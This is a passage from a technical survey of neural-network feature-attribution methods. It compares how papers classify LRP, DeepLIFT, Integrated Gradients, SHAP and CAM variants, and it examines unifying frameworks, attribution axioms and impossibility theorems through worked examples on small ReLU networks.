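Both placements are defensible because both methods combine a baseline with a backward pass. DeepLIFT can be grouped with perturbation methods if the criterion is whether a method uses the true gradient, since DeepLIFT does not. Integrated Gradients does use the true gradient, but it can be grouped with perturbation methods if the criterion is whether a method changes the input. Applying the same criterion to both methods, whichever one is chosen, would at least make their classifications comparable.

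### Placements in recent papers

These disagreements continue in papers from 2026. In May, Kim and colleagues, who sort methods by access, put LRP with the gradient methods. The same month, *Playing the network backward* put it in a relevance propagation family with deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. In October, *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues), which compares heatmaps with where people look, divided attribution methods into perturbation and propagation methods. It put both LRP and the plain gradient in the propagation group.

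All three descriptions of LRP are correct. It needs internal access, it has its own rules and it runs backward.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP also appear in different families. The table includes two papers from 2025, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

| Method | Placement | Source |
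|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | an improvement on the plain gradient | *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* |
| Integrated Gradients | path methods, discussed apart from gradient and perturbation methods | Kim and colleagues |
| SHAP | perturbation, both local and global | *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* |
| SHAP | surrogate models, with LIME | *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* |
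| SHAP and KernelSHAP | a separate group of Shapley methods | *Playing the network backward* |
| Shapley value sampling | perturbation | Stefani and colleagues |
| DeepSHAP | propagation | Stefani and colleagues |

Kim and colleagues discuss path methods separately. This suits a paper that proposes a new path, but it doesn't follow from their own criterion. Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients, so sorting by access would put it with LRP.

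SHAP appears in different families largely because the name covers several algorithms. For example, KernelSHAP and the usual version of DeepSHAP follow different procedures and give different scores on the example network.

Class activation methods have a similar problem. They all weight the channels of a convolutional layer. Grad-CAM takes the weights from derivatives, while Score-CAM uses each channel to mask the image and runs the network on the result. Ablation-CAM sets one channel at a time to zero and divides the drop in the class score by the original score. Classified by procedure, Grad-CAM is a gradient method and the other two are perturbation methods.

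With h1 and h2 of the example network as channels, Grad-CAM's weights are 1 and 2. Setting h1 to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2, and setting h2 to zero lowers it to 3, so Ablation-CAM's weights are 3/5 = 0.6 and 2/5 = 0.4. The two methods rank the channels in opposite orders. Stefani and colleagues describe Ablation-CAM's weight as a substitute for the derivative, but a slope would require dividing the drop by the channel's activation, and the formula divides it by the original output instead.

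### What a better taxonomy could fix

Mixed classification principles are the easiest cause to remove. Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that treats a method's functioning, result, scope and output format as separate dimensions. LIME could then be listed without conflict as a perturbation method under functioning, and as producing both a surrogate model and feature scores under result. Speith also suggests a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them.

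Separate dimensions would not make every survey agree, because authors would still choose which ones to emphasise. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) criticises existing taxonomies because they "rely primarily on subjective preferences" and derives its own from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. Formal definitions can make a division precise, but they can't show that it is the one a particular reader needs. For example, someone writing a new propagation rule has good reason to separate LRP from gradients, which someone with access only to a model's outputs could reasonably group together.

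When one name covers several algorithms, taxonomies could also classify each algorithm separately. KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP would have their own entries, as would Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, and LRP would need an entry for each rule. The taxonomy would be longer and less convenient as an overview, but readers could tell which calculation each entry describes.

Hybrids such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients actually combine traits of more than one family. A taxonomy can give them several labels, as Fantozzi and Naldi do. If it allows only one, it needs a tie-breaking rule, such as Søgaard's rule that a method with any backward step counts as backward. This makes placements consistent, but the choice of rule is a convention.

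Mathematical equivalence between methods is the only cause that no taxonomy can fully remove. Some equivalent methods are simply duplicates. According to *Playing the network backward*, excitation backpropagation and the z⁺ rule are the same rule, so a survey could list them in one entry under both names. Chrysostomou reports that Søgaard's book also shows that two methods developed at about the same time were identical.

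However, most equivalences hold only for certain networks. LRP-0 and gradient × input give the same scores in ReLU networks but can differ when the activation function is a sigmoid. A taxonomy based on procedure separates them even where their scores are identical. A taxonomy based on scores would group them for some networks and separate them for others, so LRP-0 would have no fixed family.

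## Can the families be written as one formula?

LRP-0 and gradient × input are calculated differently but give the same scores in every ReLU network, so a theorist may look for one formula that covers both. Ancona and colleagues found a formula that covers four methods, writing each as an input multiplied by a modified gradient. Later formulas cover as many as 26 methods, though each leaves some out.

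### Scores as coefficients

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, one simple enough to read. An additive explanation has the form

g(z) = w₀ + Σ_i w_i·z_i

where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and w_i is the feature's score. They find this form in six methods: LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three ways of estimating Shapley values. LIME fits such a model directly. For DeepLIFT, w₀ is the output at the baseline, and completeness makes g equal the network's output when every feature is present.

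The formula includes LRP because of its equivalence with DeepLIFT, but biases usually break that equivalence. For example, in the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), LRP-0 assigns all the relevance to a bias. Its additive model is therefore g = 1 whatever the inputs, although the network outputs 0 when both inputs are absent.

Many different scores fit the additive form. For the example network at (2, 1), the pairs (6, −1), (5, 0) and (4, 1) are all coefficients of an additive model that outputs 5. Lundberg and Lee therefore add three requirements. The model must match the network's output at the input, and absent features must score zero. The third requirement is that if a change to the network raises or preserves what a feature adds to every set of other features, that feature's score must not fall. They prove that only Shapley values meet all three requirements, and in the example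 these values are (5, 0).

### Removing features

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) call the usual families "loose collections of approaches that seldom share a precise mechanism". They instead describe 26 methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence.

| Method | Replacement for a removed feature | Behaviour measured | Summary |
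|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zero | one prediction | effect of removing the feature alone |
| RISE | zero | one prediction | average output when the feature is present |
| LIME for images | a default value | one prediction | coefficient of an additive model |
| KernelSHAP | values from the data, ignoring the other features | one prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | values that fit the remaining features | error over a dataset | Shapley value |
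| Permutation test | values from the data, ignoring the other features | error over a dataset | effect of removing the feature alone |

The last two are global methods, which most families of local attributions exclude. Covert and colleagues also combined the choices in new ways, producing more than 60 new methods to test.

A shorter paper on the same framework, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), points out that every removal method uses a set function, which assigns a number to each set of features kept. For the example network with a zero baseline, these numbers are the four outputs 0, 6, 1 and 5. Occlusion, RISE and the Shapley value differ only in how they combine these numbers.

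Gradient methods cannot be computed from those four numbers alone. The function y = 3x1 + x2 − x1·x2 produces the same four outputs as the example network, so occlusion, RISE and the Shapley value give both the same attributions. But at (2, 1), gradient × input gives (4, −1) for this function and (6, −1) for the example network.

The framework also leaves open how to remove a feature. Covert and colleagues prefer conditional averages, arguing that only these agree with the standard axioms of probability. But conditional averages can still give credit to a feature the network never uses, which is a drawback for debugging.

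### Fitting a simple function nearby

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring gradient and perturbation methods together. They define an explanation as the simple function g that best approximates the network f around an input x₀:

g* = argmin_g E_ξ[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

The random change ξ determines which nearby inputs are considered, and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f on them. When g is linear, eight methods differ only in their choice of ξ and ℓ.

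| Method | Inputs on which g has to fit | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the input plus vanishingly small noise | the network's gradient |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus normally distributed noise | the network's gradient |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME | the input plus normally distributed noise | the network's output |
| Integrated Gradients | the input scaled by a random number from 0 to 1 | the network's gradient |
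| Gradient × input | the input scaled by a number just below 1 | the network's gradient |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | masked copies, each method with its own weights | the network's output |
| Occlusion | copies that single out one feature | the network's output |

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the network and the closest simple function. For instance, the function 3x1 − x2 matches the example network exactly near (2, 1), but at (1, 2) it predicts 1 while the network outputs 3. It is therefore futile to ask which method is best until the user says which inputs matter.

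One suggested way to choose a method is to check whether it recovers a model that is already simple. For the linear model y = 3x1 − x2, the gradient returns the weights, 3 and −1. At the input (2, 1), gradient × input returns (6, −1), which is exactly what each input contributed to the output of 5, but not the weights. The test therefore favours the gradient, which suits users who want to know how the model responds to changes.

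Han and colleagues say that guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, FullGrad and DeepLIFT do not fit their framework. LRP is not among the eight methods the framework covers. LRP-0 could be included because it is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks, but this equivalence does not extend to the z⁺ rule.

### Separate effects and interactions

The widest coverage of propagation rules comes from Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They expand the network's output as a Taylor series around the baseline. Terms that contain a single feature make up its independent effect, ψ, and terms that contain several features make up their interaction effect, J. Each method's score is then a weighted sum:

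a_i = Σ_j w_ij·ψ(j) + Σ_S w_iS·J(S)

They illustrate this with a classifier for study rooms that computes 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. When all three are present, the book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects share an interaction of 2. The Shapley value divides the interaction equally, so the book scores 3⅔ and the desk and lamp score ⅔ each. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to each object, so the book scores 5 and the desk and lamp score 2 each. These scores sum to 9, although the output is 5.

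Deng and colleagues also prove that the interaction effect equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that needs only the network's outputs. For the example network it is

J = f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 5 − 6 − 1 + 0 = −2

The separate effects are 6 for x1 and 1 for x2, and the methods disagree about which input should bear the −2.

| Method | Charged to x1 | Charged to x2 | Scores |
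|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LRP-0 | 0 | −2 | (6, −1) |
| z⁺ rule | −2 | 0 | (4, 1) |
| Shapley value | −1 | −1 | (5, 0) |
| Occlusion | −2 | −2 | (4, −1) |

The interaction comes from h2. x1 alone sets h2 to 2, which adds 4 to the output. Adding x2 lowers h2 to 1 and the output by 2. LRP-0 assigns 4 to x1 and −2 to x2, while the z⁺ rule ignores the negative weight of x2 and assigns x1 only the remaining 2. LRP-γ lies between the two, and at γ = 0.5 it happens to match the Shapley value.

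This breakdown describes the scores at one input point after they have been computed. It doesn't define the propagation rules, since neither LRP-0 nor the z⁺ rule runs the network with an input missing. At (1, 2), the separate effects are 3 and 2 and the interaction is again −2, but both rules give (1, 2), so they now both assign the whole interaction to x1. Only occlusion and the Shapley value have formulas that fix in advance how the interaction is divided.

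ReLU networks have no derivative at their kinks, so they have no Taylor series there. The example network has a kink at its baseline, (0, 0). Deng and colleagues suggest studying a smooth substitute for ReLU, but this can change the scores. They prove that Integrated Gradients divides each interaction term according to the powers of the features in it. In 3x1 + x2 − x1·x2, both inputs have power 1 in the interaction term, so each gets half of the −2 and the scores are (5, 0). For the example network, which has the same separate effects and interaction, Integrated Gradients gives (6, −1).

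Gradient × input also fits awkwardly, because the framework defines its terms by derivatives at the baseline, while the theorem for gradient × input uses derivatives at the input. For 3x1 + x2 − x1·x2, derivatives at the baseline would give scores of (6, 1), but the method gives (4, −1).

For most propagation rules, the theorems cover one layer at a time, treating a neuron as the output and the layer below as the input. Deng and colleagues checked seven other methods numerically, on polynomials and on a small sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits. Using only first- and second-order terms, they reproduced the actual scores to within 2.7%. But their baselines were noisy copies of the input, so the short Taylor series had to approximate the network over a smaller distance than it would with a blank image as the baseline.

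### The seven reformulated families

In their 2025 survey, Deng and colleagues collect such results into a second set of seven families. A method can belong to several of these families or to none, whereas the first set put each method in one family.

| Reformulated family | Common form | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Feature additive | coefficients of g(z) = w₀ + Σ_i w_i·z_i | LRP-0, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, Shapley values, LIME |
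| Modified gradient × input | a_i = (∂ᴹf/∂x_i)·(x_i − b_i) | LRP-0, LRP-ε, Rescale rule, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients |
| Game-theoretic | a_i = Σ_S w_S·[F(x_{S∪i}) − F(x_S)], with weights that follow from axioms | Shapley and Banzhaf values, Integrated Gradients |
| Path integral | a_i = ∫ (∂f/∂γ_i)·dγ_i along a path γ | Integrated Gradients and its variants, Shapley values |
| Non-negative backpropagation | a product of matrices with no negative entries | z⁺ rule, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, RectGrad, deconvolution, guided backpropagation |
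| Feature removal | a summary of the outputs for all sets of features | 26 methods, including occlusion, RISE, LIME, Shapley values and optimised masks |
| Taylor interaction | a weighted sum of independent and interaction effects | 14 methods from the gradient, propagation and perturbation families |

Unlike the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value gives every set of other features the same weight. In the study room, the book would score 3.5 and the desk and lamp 0.5 each, leaving 0.5 of the output unexplained.

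The next table shows where the members of each original family end up.

| Original family | Reformulated families of its members |
|---|---|
| Modified gradient | non-negative backpropagation for deconvolution and guided backpropagation; none for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad |
| Gradient × input | Taylor interaction for all the main members; also modified gradient × input, game-theoretic and path integral for Integrated Gradients |
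| Layer-wise backpropagation | feature additive, modified gradient × input and Taylor interaction for LRP-0, LRP-ε and the Rescale rule; non-negative backpropagation and Taylor interaction for the z⁺ rule |
| Perturbation | feature removal for all the main members; also feature additive, game-theoretic, path integral and Taylor interaction for Shapley values |
| Influential subset | feature removal |
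| Local surrogate | feature additive and feature removal |
| Attention | none |

The map splits the propagation methods, grouping LRP-0 with the gradient methods and the z⁺ rule with deconvolution and guided backpropagation. It also connects Shapley values to path methods, because averaging over the orders in which features are added is the same as averaging over paths that raise one input at a time.

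Deng and colleagues place some methods in families that do not match their formulas. They describe RevealCancel and LRP-αβ as non-negative, but RevealCancel passes a contribution of −1 from h2 to x2, and LRP-αβ belongs in that family only when β is zero, a condition they include in their summary table. They also warn that the map may miss links that nobody has examined yet.

### Propagation as a game

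The modified-gradient form does not cover LRP-αβ. *Playing the network backward* (May 2026) covers both LRP-αβ and the gradient by describing the backward pass as a two-player game. It extends a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that a ReLU network's output is the value of such a game.

A counter starts at the output and moves back through the network. At an inactive neuron, the player whose turn it is stops the game. Otherwise, the counter moves to a neuron below with a probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight, and its value is multiplied by the total size of the weights into the current neuron. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The score of an input is the expected value that arrives there on the first player's turn minus the expected value that arrives on the opponent's:

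```
from y:    h1 gets 3·1/3 = 1       h2 gets 3·2/3 = 2
from h1:   x1 gets 1·2·1/2 = 1     x2 gets 1·2·1/2 = 1
from h2:   x1 gets 2·2·1/2 = 2     x2 gets 2·2·1/2 = 2, on the opponent's turn
total:     x1 = 1 + 2 = 3          x2 = 1 − 2 = −1
```

These are the derivatives of the example network at (2, 1).

In a second game, the players choose the route themselves, and a bonus for randomness, whose size is called the temperature, keeps them from always taking the largest contribution. At a temperature of 1, they choose each neuron with probability proportional to its contribution, and the game reproduces LRP-αβ. At lower temperatures, they choose the largest contributions more often, which produces new rules. At 0.5, the probabilities are proportional to the squares of the contributions, which changes the z⁺ scores of the example network from (4, 1) to about (4.31, 0.69).

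The exact results hold for ReLU networks, and for attention layers only if the attention weights are treated as constants. The paper calls the games "representation theorms, not mechanistic inevitabilities", because a network's design does not require this particular game. This game is also unrelated to the one behind Shapley values, in which the players are the features.

An exact representation did not make the heatmaps sensitive to what the network had learned. When the researchers replaced an image transformer's trained weights with random ones, the distribution of routes changed sharply. But the heatmaps from the version of LRP-αβ that the game reproduces exactly kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. Summing the routes into one score per pixel hid most of the change.

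### Propagation as a flow

In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) treat relevance as a flow from the output back to the inputs. Of all the flows that conserve relevance at every hidden neuron, they pick the one that divides relevance at each neuron most like a chosen reference taken from the forward pass. They measure the difference by relative entropy, which is zero when the two divisions are identical.

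The choice of reference determines the rule. The signed contributions to each neuron give LRP-0, the positive contributions alone give the z⁺ rule, and a weighted mixture of positive and negative contributions gives LRP-αβ. A conserving flow can match the proportions of any of these references exactly, so the minimum is always zero and the minimisation cannot favour one rule over another. A reference that treats all active connections as equal also qualifies, and it would give (2.5, 2.5) for the example network. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee faithful scores.

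The theory did expose a fault in LRP-αβ. With α = 2 and β = 1, the rule doubles the relevance given to positive contributions and uses negative ones to cancel the excess. In the example network at (2, 1), only h2 has a negative contribution, so the usual rule returns (16, 0) for an output of 5. Gibaru and Nyiri's version switches to the z⁺ rule at any neuron without negative contributions and returns (6, −1), which sums to the output.

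They also propose a new method, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which compares the flow with the reference connection by connection. The flow usually can't match the reference on every connection, so the method finds a compromise. In their example, one input feeds two hidden neurons equally, and these contribute 4 and 1 to the output. LRP sends 4 of the 5 units through the first neuron, while the new method sends 3.33 because it also takes the equal contributions in the lower layer into account. If the first neuron's activation becomes nine times larger and its outgoing weight nine times smaller, the network still computes the same function. The z⁺ rule still sends 4 units through that neuron, but the new method now sends 4.29, so it lacks implementation invariance.

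Gibaru and Nyiri tested attribution rules on 200 photographs with VGG16. They blurred patches in order of relevance and measured the gap between the results of blurring the least relevant patches first and the most relevant first. The z⁺ rule scored 0.431 and LRP-0 scored 0.053, compared with about zero for random relevance scores. Both rules are solutions of the same minimisation problem, so nobody could have predicted from the shared theory which would do better.

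### Does fitting more frameworks make a method sounder?

In their 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues suggest that a system covering more methods is more likely to capture what is essential to attribution. The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues similarly treats a method's membership in many of the reformulated families as a sign that it is theoretically sound, though not a guarantee that it is faithful in practice. According to the survey, Shapley values belong to five of the seven families and Integrated Gradients to four.

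A formula can cover many methods simply because it excludes very little, which is a problem for the claim about systems. Any pair of scores that sums to 5 for the example network equals the separate effects, 6 and 1, plus some division of the −2. Even (2.5, 2.5) fits, if x1's share of the −2 is −3.5 and x2's is 1.5. Montavon and colleagues' two useless heatmaps, which spread the output evenly or give it all to the first pixel, fit both this decomposition and the additive form. On the example network, giving everything to the first input even produces the Shapley values, (5, 0).

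The 2023 paper adds principles that rule out some methods. A method should give each feature its whole independent effect and divide each interaction fully, and only once, among the features involved. Occlusion fails because it counts the −2 interaction twice. But the attributions (6, −1), (5, 0) and (4, 1) all satisfy the principles, so they don't determine whether x2 raised or lowered the output.

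The number of families a method belongs to is no better as a test of the method. LRP-ε belongs to three of the reformulated families and gradient × input to two, although they return identical scores in a ReLU network when ε is negligible. The plain gradient belongs to none, but it would belong to one if the survey had included the framework of Han and colleagues among the seven. The families also overlap. Shapley values count as both game-theoretic and removal-based because of the same calculation on masked inputs, so the two memberships are hardly independent evidence. A high count may also partly reflect how much theorists have studied a method.

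A framework is more useful when it includes a test that a method can fail. Han and colleagues' framework, for instance, lets a user choose a neighbourhood and measure how badly an explanation fits the network there. Even from a good fit, the user can infer little about the network beyond that neighbourhood unless they already know something about it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that explanations from common methods add nothing to a user's knowledge of a model beyond the prediction itself, unless the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. If the example network were linear and the user knew this, they could work out its output everywhere from the gradient (3, −1) and one prediction. Without that assumption, they can't use the same gradient to predict the network's behaviour at (1, 2), where both slopes are 1.

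## Which properties do the families share, and can a method have them all?

Axioms are stricter than shared formulas, because one small counterexample can show that a method breaks them. Several published claims about which methods satisfy which axioms fail on networks of two or three neurons.

### The axioms

Completeness is the most familiar axiom. Shrikumar and colleagues call DeepLIFT's version summation-to-delta. Sundararajan and colleagues define five more axioms. Here f and g are networks, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and a_i is the score of feature i.

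- Sensitivity (a): if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then a_i ≠ 0.
- Sensitivity (b), also called the dummy axiom: if f does not depend on feature i, then a_i = 0.
- Implementation invariance: if f and g give the same output for every input, they receive the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for αf + βg are α times the scores for f plus β times the scores for g.
- Symmetry: if swapping features i and j never changes the output, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, then a_i = a_j.

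The plain gradient breaks sensitivity (a) wherever the output has saturated. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation break it because they set negative backward signals to zero at each ReLU. In the network y = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), raising x2 from 0 to 1 while x1 stays at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But the signal passed back to the ReLU of x2 is never positive, so x2 always scores zero under both methods.

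### How the axioms depend on each other

LRP satisfies completeness by way of conservation. If the fractions M_jk leaving each neuron k add up to 1, the total relevance of the lower layer is

Σ_j R_j = Σ_j Σ_k M_jk·R_k = Σ_k R_k·(Σ_j M_jk) = Σ_k R_k

which is the total of the layer above. Repeating this from the output down to the input gives Σ_i a_i = f(x). Sarpong and Commey write that LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all divide up f(x) − f(x′), but for LRP this holds only if the output at the baseline is zero.

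Both papers also state that completeness implies sensitivity (a), which is not quite true. Suppose a method always assigns the whole change in output to the first feature. Moving from baseline (2, 0) to input (2, 1) changes the example network's output from 6 to 5, so this method returns (−1, 0). These scores are complete, but x2 scores zero even though it is the only feature that changed. The implication holds if we also require features equal to their baseline values to score zero. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT meet this requirement because they multiply by x_i − x′_i.

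Linearity and sensitivity (b) together imply implementation invariance. If two networks f and g compute the same function, the network f − g always outputs zero. It depends on no feature, so by sensitivity (b) all its scores are zero. By linearity, those scores are the scores of f minus the scores of g, so f and g have the same scores. A linear method that lacks implementation invariance therefore violates sensitivity (b).

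### The methods compared

Sarpong and Commey check 27 methods against nine axioms. The table below covers the main methods and the six axioms defined here, with corrections from the original papers and the calculations in this section. A dagger marks entries where their matrix gives an unconditional yes or no that doesn't hold. Their matrix also gives LRP a single row, although its rules behave too differently to share one.

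| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, fixed baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain gradient | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes† |
| Gradient × input, ReLU networks | without biases | no | yes | yes | yes | yes† |
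| LRP-0, ReLU networks | without biases† | no | yes | yes | yes | yes† |
| z⁺ rule | without biases† | no | no | no | no† | no |
| DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, no multiplicative gates | yes | yes | no† | no | yes | no† |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Occlusion of single features | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | depends on weights | depends on copies† | depends on weights | yes | without penalty† | depends on sampling† |

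The gradient is symmetric because interchangeable features with equal values have equal derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME's altered copies of the input may all lie in a flat part of the function, which would break sensitivity (a). This can happen when the copies differ from the input by small random changes. Replacing whole features with their baseline values does reveal the change in output, although LIME's penalty can still push a small score to zero.

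The entries for Integrated Gradients also need a condition. The original paper claims completeness for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, point out that this is false in general, because the gradient has to exist at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. The function max(x1, x2), for example, has a kink at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Most software treats the slope of ReLU at zero as 0, so Integrated Gradients returns (0, 1) if the network computes the maximum as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), and (1, 0) if it uses x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1). Trained weights rarely line up this exactly, so the problem is probably uncommon.

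### Do LRP and DeepLIFT have implementation invariance?

Sundararajan and colleagues say that DeepLIFT and LRP do not have this property. Sarpong and Commey put "yes" for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the standard LRP rules in one table, but mark both methods as conditional in their main matrix. Whether LRP has the property depends on the rule.

Two networks can compute the same function for inputs of zero or more:

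```
A:   y = x1 + x2
B:   y = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1)
```

At (1, 1), both output 2, and B's hidden neurons have values of 3 and 1. LRP-0 and the z⁺ rule both give (1, 1) for A. For B they differ:

```
LRP-0:   hidden neurons get 3/2 of 2 = 3 and −1/2 of 2 = −1
         x1 = 2/3 of 3 − 1 = 1       x2 = 1/3 of 3 = 1

z⁺:      hidden neurons get 2 and 0
         x1 = 2/3 of 2 = 4/3         x2 = 1/3 of 2 = 2/3
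```

LRP-0 gives the same scores for both networks because it equals gradient × input in ReLU networks, and derivatives depend only on the function the network computes. B's first neuron counts x1 twice and the second subtracts the extra copy, but the z⁺ rule leaves out the subtraction.

The z⁺ rule also breaks symmetry in this example, since x1 and x2 are interchangeable in the function and have equal values but get different attributions. It breaks linearity too. Applied separately, the rule gives (2, 1) for ReLU(2·x1 + x2) and (1, 0) for ReLU(x1), a difference of (1, 1), but it gives (4/3, 2/3) for the whole function. A second function, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), shows that the rule violates sensitivity (b). This function equals x1 when neither input is negative, yet at (1, 1) the rule gives half the credit to x2.

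LRP-ε behaves like LRP-0 when ε is tiny. With ε = 1, the value in the tissue study described earlier, it gives (0.67, 0.67) for A and (0.67, 0.50) for B, because each extra layer absorbs some more relevance.

The 2017 counterexample for DeepLIFT uses these two networks:

```
f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))
```

Their inner values differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both output zero. At (3, 1), both output 1. With a zero baseline, the Rescale rule works as follows:

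```
f:   last ReLU:    input −1 → 1, output 0 → 1, multiplier 1/2
     scores:       x1 = 3·1/2 = 1.5      x2 = −1·1/2 = −0.5

g:   inner ReLU:   input −1 → 2, output 0 → 2, multiplier 2/3
     last ReLU:    input 0 → 1, output 0 → 1, multiplier 1
     scores:       x1 = 3·2/3 = 2        x2 = −1
```

Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. The network f − g always outputs zero, but the Rescale rule gives it scores of −0.5 and 0.5, so the rule violates sensitivity (b). Sarpong and Commey mark the rule as linear and as satisfying sensitivity (b), which together would guarantee implementation invariance.

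RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g, but it fails on another pair. ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1) − 1) are equal for all inputs, yet at (2, 1) RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second.

LRP-0 gives (3, −1) for both f and g if the biases receive their share of relevance. Some versions leave biases out of the denominator and divide all the relevance among the inputs. These versions give f and g different attributions, the same ones the Rescale rule gives, which may be why Sundararajan and colleagues reported that LRP violates implementation invariance. The Rescale rule satisfies implementation invariance in ReLU networks without biases if the baseline is zero, because it then equals gradient × input.

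Training seldom produces two networks with exactly the same function, but engineers do rewrite finished networks, for example by merging a normalisation layer into the layer before it to save time. Such a change preserves the predictions but may alter a z⁺ heatmap. In transformers, even the order of multiplication can change AttnLRP's scores, as You et al. showed.

### Satisfying all six, and asking for more

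The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy all six axioms, so a method can have them all, but the two can still give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), because x1 is the smaller number along the whole line from baseline to input, so a small change in x2 never affects the output. The Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5), because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". The two methods also give different attributions to x2 in the example network, so the six axioms don't settle its effect there.

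Some further requirements do conflict with the six. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that an attribution cannot both be complete and depend only on the network's weights within each linear region. The example network equals 3x1 − x2 around (2, 1), and its output rises from 5 to 8 when x1 rises from 2 to 3. Scores that depended only on the weights would be constant across that region, so they couldn't add up to both 5 and 8. The plain gradient is constant there, so it is not complete.

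Continuity can conflict with recourse, which means advising someone how to change their input to get a better outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Fokkema and colleagues that continuous methods can fail at recourse near a model's decision boundary. The right advice can switch from raising a feature to lowering it there, but a continuous score cannot jump from positive to negative.

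*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and order every pair of features. Equally good models can rely on different features, so a faithful ranking for one model can reverse the order for another. The proof is four lines long and has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

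### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem about what a user can infer from a feature's attribution score. Suppose the user wants to know how the output responds when feature j changes slightly from its current value, for example whether a slightly higher credit score would raise the chance of a loan. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linearity here is a weaker condition than usual. It requires that when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

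The theorem assumes that the baseline, which can be a single input or a whole dataset, includes values of feature j outside the small neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Three functions of a single input show the reasoning. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0:

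```
p(x) = ReLU(x)                       p(0) = 0   p(2) = 2   slope at 2:   1
q(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)     q(0) = 0   q(2) = 2   slope at 2:  −1
r(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(1 − x)       r(0) = 5   r(2) = 2   slope at 2:   1
```

With one feature, completeness fixes the score as the output at 2 minus the output at 0. So p and q both score 2, although raising x raises one and lowers the other. The function r scores −3, although it is identical to p near the input. In general, whatever the function's behaviour near x, one can change the function elsewhere to produce any desired score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

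No rule based on the score alone can therefore tell p from q. Bilodeau and colleagues state this in the language of statistical tests:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

These are the test's worst-case chances of being right about models with one behaviour and about models with the other. A coin toss is right half the time in each case, so the best complete and linear method does no better than guessing.

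They prove that Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values meet the theorem's conditions, and expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values. Some methods that the theorem doesn't formally cover also fail on the three functions. Occlusion and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both give 2, 2 and −3. Results differ within the propagation family, since LRP-0 gives 2, −2 and 2, which have the correct signs, while the z⁺ rule gives 2 for both p and q.

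A score near zero does not by itself show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of clinical trials that used Shapley values to decide which eligibility rules mattered. The study concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's survival measure. By the theorem, this conclusion requires further assumptions about the model.

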